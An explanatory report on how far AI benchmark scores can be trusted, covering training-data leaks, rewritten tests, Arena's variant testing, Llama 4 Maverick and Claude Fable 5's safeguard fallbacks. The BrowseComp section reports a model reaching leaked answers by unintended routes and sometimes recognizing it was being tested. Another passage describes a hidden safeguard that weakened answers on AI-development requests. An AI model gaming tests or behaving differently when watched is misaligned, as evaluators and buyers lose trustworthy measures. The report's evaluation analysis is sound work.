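The usual defence against training leaks is an overlap filter, which removes any training text that shares a long run of words with a test question, for example 13 words in a row. Computer scientists call such a run an n-gram, where n is the number of words.

Suppose a test question reads "A train leaves at 3 pm and travels at 60 km/h. How far has it gone by 5 pm?" A reworded version might be "Setting off at three in the afternoon, a train keeps up a speed of 60 km/h. What distance has it covered two hours later?" A model that learns the answer to one has learned the answer to the other, but the two versions never share more than two words in a row. A German translation would share only the number and the unit. If the developer lowered the limit to two words, the filter would delete nearly everything.

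Arena, which runs a public ranking of models, pointed out this weakness when developers were using overlap filters for GPT-4 and Llama 2. It found that rewording or translating test questions also got them past a second kind of filter, which represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and looks for close matches. This filter also needs a cut-off, and a strict one lets reworded questions through, while a loose one removes ordinary exercises on the same subject.

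Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a long random code, in a test's files. GPQA's files contain one. Developers can discard any document that contains the code, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it from memory. But the code doesn't protect copies that omit it, such as questions that a program has extracted and rewritten.

After the leak, the Soofi team began keeping a list of the parts of each dataset it may use, based on the original publication. This addresses the actual mistake. The team also now screens the final training data for n-gram overlap with every test in its evaluation. That screen alone would probably have missed the GPQA questions, because they were reworded and some were in German.

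Filtering also doesn't settle what to do about training questions that resemble a test's but weren't taken from it, since two people can independently write nearly the same exercise. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the open training data of Olmo 3, the strongest fully open competitor to Soofi S, and found material that works much like a sample of benchmark questions. The paper calls the result shallow generalization, in which a model improves on questions typical of one benchmark without improving as much in the wider skill. This would mislead a buyer much as a leak would, even though nobody had made a mistake.

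### Answers found during the test

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some of the answers have since leaked online. An evaluator cannot cut off the model's internet access, as Scale did for the repaired SWE-bench Pro, because the model has to search the web to answer the questions. Anthropic instead blocks certain sources and checks the logs afterwards for answers that the model reached in an unintended way.

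In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, because an improved check had found cases that the original one missed. In the test with several copies of the model working together, the check flagged 11 problems, or 0.9% of the benchmark. The model sometimes recognized that it was taking a test. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran the 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which matches the loss of three problems out of 1,266. For a single copy, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

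The standard error from the choice of questions is about one percentage point, four times as large as either of these corrections. In the same card, the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases. None of these changes would have altered a sensible buyer's choice.

That conclusion applies only to these runs, not to web access in general. On SWE-bench Pro, one model's score fell 15.6 points when Scale blocked the site it had been copying from. The count of 11 is a minimum, since the earlier check missed those cases and the new one may have missed others.

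### What the model knew before it searched

Checking the logs cannot detect answers a model learned in training. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore ran BrowseComp with no search tools and no written reasoning before the answer. The model still got 24.0% right, which is a sign of prior exposure because the questions are meant to require a search. However, in some answers the model worked through the options at length from general knowledge. Among the short answers, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper limit on memorization.

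With its tools, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. Suppose it had memorized the answers to 15.1% of the questions and got all of those right. Its score on the rest would then be (86.9 − 15.1) / 84.9, or 84.6%. If the memorized questions were otherwise typical, it would also have scored 84.6% on the whole test without memorization, a drop of just over two points. If it would have failed all the memorized questions otherwise, its score on the whole test would have been 71.8%. The true figure is probably much closer to 84.6%, because a model that finds most answers by searching would have found many of these too.

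Even two points matter when models score close together. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points on BrowseComp, and the card doesn't give Opus 4.6's score without tools. If Mythos Preview had seen more of the answers in training, that could explain much of its lead, so the lead is weak evidence that it searches better. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview used about a fifth as much text per question as Opus 4.6. This is a stronger reason to prefer it, although a model that already knows an answer would also need less searching.

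### Writing the test again

Filters and log checks look for traces of a leak. A more direct method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores as well on them. If it has memorized the old answers, it should do worse on the new questions. However, it is difficult to make the new test exactly as hard as the old one.

The best-known early attempt is ImageNetV2, a new test set for the image-classification benchmark ImageNet, built in 2019 by Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They followed the original method as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new photographs from Flickr and asking crowd workers similar questions about them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across the models they tested. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and models with higher scores on the old test did not have larger drops. Years of tuning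 to the old test would have produced the opposite pattern. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and most of the drop disappeared when they kept only photographs on which more of the workers had agreed.

GSM1k, from 2024, applied the idea to language models. Researchers at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. They matched the two tests on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (an early draft of the paper put the largest drop at 13), while the scores of the leading models at the time hardly dropped. Models that could reproduce GSM8K's text more easily also tended to lose more points, which links at least part of the loss to memorization.

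The 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a rewritten version of CharXiv Reasoning, a test that asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found that most of the test's questions and answers were in the model's training data, and it rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. A new question might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

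Anthropic concluded that contamination probably didn't meaningfully raise its CharXiv score. The evidence supports that, but less firmly than a test like GSM1k would. All three models improved, which suggests that the new items were a little easier, and this could hide a small drop from memorized answers no longer helping. With 100 items, the standard error is also around 3 or 4 points. And Anthropic reused many of the charts, so a model that had memorized a chart could still benefit.

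Some benchmarks can't be rewritten this way. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test built from exams and textbooks, in its training data. Only a few questions had obvious variants, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the card. Two months earlier, it had reported 73.9% on MMMU-Pro for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was right to leave the score out, and buyers would benefit if developers did this more often.

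### Questions that are new or private

Annual competitions supply new questions without extra work. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data for Mythos Preview, so the model could not have trained on the problems. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The competition has only six problems, but a gap of 55 points is too large to attribute to luck on a few of them. Opus 4.6 had scored 99.8% on a 2025 high-school competition, but its card warned that contamination might have inflated the result.

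Researchers often treat a drop in scores on newer questions as a sign that a model had memorized older ones. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this inference. The inference calls for caution because newer questions may also be harder or cover different subjects. ImageNetV2 showed how far scores can fall when the questions change only slightly.

Another solution is to keep the questions private. ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has public questions as well as a semi-private set that developers do not train on. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had wrongly stated that the model trained only on the public practice puzzles. In fact, the training data had also included the public test puzzles. A chart in the card had shown scores on that public test, and Anthropic replaced them with scores on the semi-private set. Without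 a private set, there would have been no clean score to print. (Whether private tests also take longer to saturate is a separate question.)

### When a ranking survives

If old and new tests give different scores, a buyer might still trust the order of the models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine about his new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their flaws, and much of his answer is that rankings are more stable than scores. A score of 76% depends on how hard the questions are, so there is no reason to expect the same score on other questions. But if the new questions are harder for all models alike, every score falls and the order stays the same. ImageNetV2 is the standard example of this.

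The argument depends on the models having prepared in similar ways. Soofi S is the only one of the compared models known to have trained on the GPQA questions. Among the nine models in the report's two main tables, it came second on GPQA Diamond with 43.4%. Before the phase of training that included the questions, it scored 32.3%, which would have placed it sixth, behind Qwen3.5, Ministral 3, Gemma 3, Nemotron and Olmo 3. The exact place means little, because only three questions separate fourth from sixth, and sixth is a pessimistic estimate, since some of the later gain was probably real. But a clear second place is still different from a place in the middle, so a buyer who trusted only the order would have been misled as well.

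According to The Decoder, however, the developers found that the overall ranking of the models stayed the same without GPQA. Averaging over many tests reduces the effect of an error in one of them. In an average of 25 tests, an 11-point error on one test moves the result by less than half a point. This would not have helped a buyer who cared mainly about science, and it would not work if the same mistake had affected many of the tests.

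GSM1k supports the same conclusion as the GPQA case. Scores fell much further for some model families than for others on its new problems, so models with similar GSM8K scores could score differently on them. Hardt and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same practice material for a test before comparing them. This might help even without a leak. QA-base, for example, also contained legitimate practice questions from other benchmarks, and Soofi S went through those ten times too. A competitor that had never practised could score lower on those benchmarks without being less able. But the remedy requires access to each model's training process, so a buyer could apply it to open models but not to most commercial ones.

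Even if none of its questions had leaked, GPQA Diamond would no longer separate the top models. As of September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the best score as 95.45% and the next as 95.20%, a difference of half a question out of 198. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

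## When the tested version is not the released one: Llama 4 and Claude Fable 5

Even with new questions and a fair grader, a score can mislead buyers if the tested version of a model differs from the one they can get. This happened with Llama 4 in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a site that ranks models by users' votes. Claude Fable 5 raised a related problem in June 2026. Its safeguards passed some requests to an older model, so a tester could end up scoring two models under one name.

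### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads two answers from models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why the site does not simply rank models by their share of wins, which would favour a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends on their ratings, R_A and R_B:

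P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1,300 and B 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their contests, ignoring ties. A 17-point lead gives a win rate of only 52.4%. The method can use shared opponents to rank two models that have never been compared directly, but it assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

### Llama 4 Maverick

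In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is an older rating method that LMArena used at first.) That score put Meta in second place.

People could not download the experimental version, which Meta had tuned for conversation. That tuning helps on Arena, where people vote for the answer they like better. The Decoder reports that the experimental version dropped to fifth place under Arena's "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The downloadable version ranked far lower when Arena added it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post from 11 April that puts it in 32nd place.

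Meta had not kept the difference entirely secret. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the model's name on Arena included the word "Experimental" and that the site did not expressly forbid customized versions. But there was no notice that the result did not apply to the free model. In a statement Willison also quotes, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. A company planning to run Maverick on its own computers could learn almost nothing from the second-place ranking, because it could not obtain the model that had earned it.

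### Testing many versions and publishing one

Meta had also tested many other versions on Arena. Singh and colleagues analysed records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025, including models' answers about their own identity, to trace anonymous models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google between January and March. Arena told developers how their private variants had scored, but published scores only for the models that developers released.

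A developer that picks the best of several noisy scores will get a higher score by luck alone. Suppose it submits ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,300, and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The slope of the formula above gives a standard error of about 347/√n after n votes, which is 11 points here. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 1.54 × 11 = 17 points too high, and the developer can publish 1,317. With 27 variants, the expected gain is 22 points.

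Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher score and withhold the other benefits from this noise.

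The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. A simulation in the paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from 10 variants. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is reasonable if the gain comes from luck alone. For 20 variants to produce a 50-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the 11 points of noise from 1,000 votes.

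The larger gains are possible only if the variants differ. Two versions of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097 in the same study. Choosing the better of two different models is not luck, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But testing several versions gives a developer an advantage over a competitor that tests only one, and the winner may be the variant that best suits Arena's voters, as Maverick's experimental version did.

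Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

Private testing also lets developers collect the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that a model can learn to do better on Arena's kind of prompt, though they found little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result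 does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

### Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time, but Arena did neither. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score stayed provisional until the released model had 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks a score as preliminary if the model was first tested anonymously, until it has enough new votes. In the example above, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000 would reduce the expected excess from 17 points to about 6.

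New votes would not have corrected Maverick's second place, because people would still have been voting on a model other than the released one. Arena now requires developers that want a score listed before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. It removes the listing if the two differ. Developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw those they don't like. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a score that is no longer preliminary than to one from launch day.

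### One model behind two names

Anthropic released the same model under two names in June 2026. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and put Fable 5 on general sale with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and other risky subjects. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and users received a notice. Customers who connected their own software through Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a fallback to another model.

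The system card lists the two versions separately, which shows some of the effect. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, a difference of about two tasks. (The Decoder had credited Fable 5 with the 80.3%.) On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Anthropic ran at high effort, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If those attempts account for the whole gap, the takeover cut their success rate by about 18 percentage points.

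For other tests, the card's summary gives a score for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. One is HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, on which Mythos 5 scored 62.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 59.3%. A hospital considering Fable 5 could not buy Mythos 5, and at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 otherwise performed much like Mythos 5. That average covers all users, and a biologist or a security engineer would have seen far more fallbacks.

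### Scoring the model or the product

Outside testers could not get access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score Fable 5 when a classifier triggered a fallback answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares their decisions. Artificial Analysis (2026) accepted the fallback answers, which it recorded on about 8% of tasks, and placed Fable 5 first on its index. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with the fallback on, but the firm calculated a second set that counted any task needing the fallback as a failure. It did the same for Fable 5.1 in September.

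| Test | Model | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The overall index hardly changes, but the GPQA score falls from 93.18% to 55.56%, a loss of about 75 of the 198 questions. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. The 93.18% fairly describes what a user of Anthropic's apps would have received in June, while a customer using the API without a fallback would have got something closer to 55.56%. Neither figure measures the underlying model's scientific knowledge. The best evidence of that is Mythos 5's 94.1% in the system card.

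SRE Bench matters more to the firm in the first section that wants an agent to manage its web servers. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fallback models helped with 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks, and Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67, or 42%. The firm could expect a similar result only if its own work rarely triggered the classifiers, and those 67 tasks may have been easier than the other 195.

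A score for the underlying model is useful to Anthropic's vetted partners and to people assessing its dangers, because an attacker might get past the safeguards. Most buyers need a score for the product, with the fallback set as they will use it. The most helpful reports give the parts separately. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. If a fraction f of a buyer's tasks would trigger the fallback, a rough estimate of the success rate is:

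(1 − f) × 22.8% + f × 17.6%

This gives 22.7% for a bank with f = 0.02 and 18.6% for a chemical company with f = 0.8. The estimate assumes that the buyer's tasks are about as hard as those in the test. Since Opus 4.8 cost half as much per unit of text, the chemical company might do better to buy it directly.

Some testers could not produce a score. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, would not expose its private questions on those terms. In the first two days after the launch, testers also faced a hidden safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes how it made the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologized and replaced it with a visible fallback, so testers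 can now find fallbacks in their logs and score them separately.

### The same name after an update

Anthropic later changed the safeguards but kept the name Fable 5. When the model returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The data company Mercor tested the model before and after the change. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on the company's software engineering benchmark in June. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% after the change. Scores on tasks that involve building and connecting systems fell by only two points, but scores on debugging tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a separate test of professional-services work,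 the score barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%. The new classifier probably caused the drop, because the loss was concentrated in the kind of work Anthropic had warned about.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests, with Claude Opus 5 now answering the requests that still triggered one. Fable 5's June score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond without fallback answers therefore probably understates what a science customer would get after August. For a company using Fable 5 for debugging in July, however, the June score was about 19 points too high for the product it was then using.

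## Four model launches in September 2026: what the score tables disclosed

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all announced new models, each with a table of benchmark scores. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 the next day, trying to keep pace with the other three, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in the same few days. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables and noted that a reader who saw only them might think Muse Spark was the best coding model and Fable 5.1 was far behind.

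That impression comes largely from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from the startup Datacurve. Muse Spark scored 75.4%, Astra 74.1%, Gemini 73.7% and Fable 5.1 67.4%. Each company tested its own model and chose its own settings, so the scores are not a ranking from one experiment.

### Four separate runs of DeepSWE

All four companies used version 1.1 of the benchmark. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that this version keeps the original tasks but grades each agent's code in a clean, isolated environment. The companies disclosed the following settings.

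| Model | Score | Harness | Effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | mini-swe-agent | max |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | not named | best result at any level |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | mini-swe | high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | not named | max |

Meta's and Google's settings come from Tenten's summaries of their methodology pages in two developer blog posts, *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) and one on Gemini. DeepSWE's public leaderboard runs every model in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness, so Meta's and Google's scores are the easiest to compare with it. On 4 September, the leaderboard had Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73%. It did not yet list Muse Spark 1.3.

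Muse Spark scored 75.4% on DeepSWE at its max setting, which most customers could not use. Meta was holding back max for more safety tests and had released only the lower settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) had early access and compared max with the next setting down, xhigh. Max scored 86% against xhigh's 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 52% against 47% on a test of customer support at a bank. A developer using Muse Spark in early September would probably have got slightly less than 75.4% on DeepSWE.

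The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, which is two tasks out of 113. With scores near 74%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 4 points. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the launch tables contain only averages.

OpenAI's method adds another small uncertainty. *GPT-6 Astra* reports "the maximum at any effort", and choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the reported score, as it did on Arena. If OpenAI ran each task five times at each effort level, the run-to-run error would be up to 1.8 points, and if three levels were equally good, the best of the three would be about 1.6 points too high on average. OpenAI does not give the number of trials, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

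Fable 5.1 solved nine fewer tasks than Muse Spark, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. It also scored below the 69.9% that OpenAI's table gives for the older Fable 5. Anthropic attributes the low score to the grading. Its staff read transcripts of failed attempts and found that Fable 5.1 had implemented some ambiguous tasks more thoroughly than required, for instance by checking inputs and raising errors. These solutions then failed hidden tests written around a single reference solution.

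This is plausible, since an outside audit had found that 29 of DeepSWE's prompts left out a requirement. But Anthropic does not state how many failures had this cause, and Datacurve had estimated that its graders rejected correct work only 1.1% of the time. Some buyers would also count unrequested additions as a fault in the model.

Fable 5.1 ranked last of the four models on DeepSWE but did much better on broader tests. OpenAI's own table includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for which one outside firm tests all the models. Fable 5.1 leads it with 65.7, against 61.2 for Astra and 58.7 for Gemini. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, judged it the most capable public model at its release "by a healthy margin".

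### Where the rivals' figures came from

Each company also published scores for competitors' models, most of them copied from other sources. According to Marie, Google states on its methodology page that results for other companies' models come from their developers unless noted otherwise. For DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, Google used the public leaderboards. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), omits these details and refers readers to the methodology page. Tenten reports that Meta used the highest comparable figure from its own runs, official leaderboards and competitors' announcements, and warned that its settings for other companies' models were a best effort.

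OpenAI explains a few of its borrowed figures in footnotes. Readers can trace others by matching them to published scores. Its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE is the figure in Anthropic's system card. On Humanity's Last Exam, it repeats Anthropic's scores for three Claude models (65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%), all higher than Astra's 57.2%.

OpenAI's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0 also changed after the launch. An early copy of the table, reproduced by the software company Vellum, listed Opus 5 at 52.3% and Fable 5 at 42.0%, the results of Anthropic's own runs. OpenAI's page now lists them at 52.6% and 44.5%. The new Fable 5 figure matches the public leaderboard. Astra's score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. The changes are small, but the footnotes do not mention them, and a buyer who saved the first table would not know which figures to trust.

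One row can also mix sources. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, OpenAI lists 52.6% for Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's run with ten trials per task. Its figures for Opus 5 (30.0%) and Fable 5 (21.4%) come from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, which used three trials per task. Anthropic had measured Fable 5 at 24.7%. Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 is therefore 31 points in OpenAI's table and 28 in Anthropic's.

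Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a competitor's published score, which may be fairer than re-running the model in an unfamiliar harness. But a company runs new tests on its own model with its latest harness and best settings, while its competitors' results may be older.

FrontierCode tests whether a model's code is fit to merge into a real project. Graders fail a task if the model changes any file outside the task's scope. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files, unrelated clean-up and complexity, and reported 64.5% on the larger version of the test. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope changes, but reported the 63.6% it got without one. OpenAI printed the two figures side by side and disclosed its instruction. Its Codex product uses a similar one, so 64.5% may well describe what Codex customers get. Astra's 0.9-point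 lead is no evidence that it is the better model, since Fable 5.1 might have gained as much from the same instruction.

### Why Opus 5 has two AutomationBench scores

The largest mismatch between the tables is on AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier. The model must complete office work in a simulated company, using applications such as email, calendars and customer records. Anthropic and OpenAI both report a score of 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports 50.3% for the same model.

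The likely cause is that two organisations score the same benchmark differently. On Zapier's own leaderboard, which Anthropic cites, a model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check on the applications' final state. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a second leaderboard, run with Zapier's help on 657 of its private tasks. The main score on this second leaderboard is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a guardrail, such as a business rule. The tasks have nearly 12,000 checks in total, about 18 per task. A model that misses one of a task's objectives but breaks no rule scores zero for that task on Zapier's leaderboard, while Artificial Analysis gives it most of the credit.

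As a rough check, Fable 5 scored 17% on Zapier's leaderboard and 48.6% on the other, so a change of scoring rule can easily move a score by the 23 points that separate Opus 5's two results. Meta's figures for Muse Spark (49.6%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (46.7%) are also in the range typical of the second leaderboard. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, since Meta's table is labelled only "AutomationBench" and does not name the scoring rule.

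Confusing the two leaderboards could badly mislead someone tracking progress. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. Compared with Fable 5.1's 31.4% on Zapier's leaderboard in September, that would look like a jump of 48 points in three months.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores differ less, at 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 18.1% in OpenAI's. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) recorded the 18.1% score in July, so Anthropic may have used a later run or another effort level.

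Other mismatches have clearer explanations. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's, all counting partial credit. Anthropic used the August release with its own fixes to the tasks' set-up and grading, and warned that its results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that works without internet access. According to Marie, Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement.

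OpenAI re-ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of doctors' conversations with an AI. Fable 5 scored 60.9%, against 63.3% in Anthropic's system card, and Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, against 62.1%. Each company used one of its own models as the judge. Astra scored 63.4%, which is 2.5 points above OpenAI's figure for Fable 5 but only 0.1 above Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures are better for this comparison because the same judge scored both models, though a neutral judge would be better still.

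Google published two sets of Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for the same two models. In the launch results that Tenten summarises, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.4% and its predecessor, 3.7 Flash, scores 85.8%. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 90.8% and 81.6%. A customer deciding whether to upgrade would see a gain of 3.6 points in one document and 9.2 in the other. Most of the difference comes from the older model's score, which suggests that Google tested that model under two sets of conditions.

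### How the same model gets different scores

Several published experiments show how much test conditions affect scores. In one, the SWE-agent harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points with no change to the model.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports scores with and without tools. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, the model scored 42.6% from the image alone and 86.2% when it could also run code and crop the image. On GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, tools made little difference (85.4% without them and 85.1% with them). The effect of a harness therefore depends on the test, so subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for it.

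The input format can also affect the score. OfficeQA Pro is a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic supplied the bulletins as extracted text and measured 67.1% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The data company Databricks supplied them as images and measured 57.9% for Fable 5. Safeguards may account for some of the gap, but Anthropic reports that reading the raw files lowers every model's score substantially. A firm with an archive of scanned paper should expect a score closer to the lower figure.

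More effort usually raises a score. The code-editor company Cursor tested Fable 5.1 in its own product, where it solved 68.0% of tasks at medium effort and 73.4% at max. On FrontierCode, however, the model's overall score peaked at medium effort. Its code was correct more often at higher effort, but it also made more small changes that nobody had asked for, which lowered the score.

The effort setting also changes the price. In Cursor's test, Fable 5.1 at medium effort cost $3.53 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort cost $5.69 and solved 67.2% of tasks. Dividing cost by success rate gives $5.19 per solved task for Fable 5.1 and $8.47 for Sol. For a company with a fixed budget, cost per solved task is more useful than the 0.8-point difference in the models' scores.

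Limits on time and turns can sharply lower the score of a model that works slowly. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and stopped each attempt after 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it reached the limits less often. The table shows the lower figure next to Astra's 39.0%, and a footnote gives the higher one. Astra is far ahead either way, but the turn limit exaggerates its lead over the older model.

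Hardware has a similar effect. If a task involves compiling a large program and the test machine runs out of memory, the model fails even though its commands were right. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench as very sensitive to time limits and computing resources. Version 4.0 has longer time limits, and a few tasks get more memory and processing power. Anthropic thinks these changes have also reduced the influence of the harness, which uses some of the machine's memory. It thinks which company hosts the test environment may still affect a few tasks.

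Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which the test software fails. On Toolathlon, a test of using office and web applications, the official harness produced no attempt in 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs. The public leaderboard counts these as failures and gives the model 76.2%. Without them, its score would be 78.9%, close to the 79.9% that Anthropic measured in its own harness.

### What Anthropic's system card discloses

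Anthropic gives much more detail than the launch tables. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 it names the harness (Claude Code), the effort level, the number of trials and the standard error. It also compares its results with the public leaderboard. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's runs and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The close match is useful evidence that Anthropic's set-up did not favour its models, though the leaderboard did not yet include Fable 5.1.

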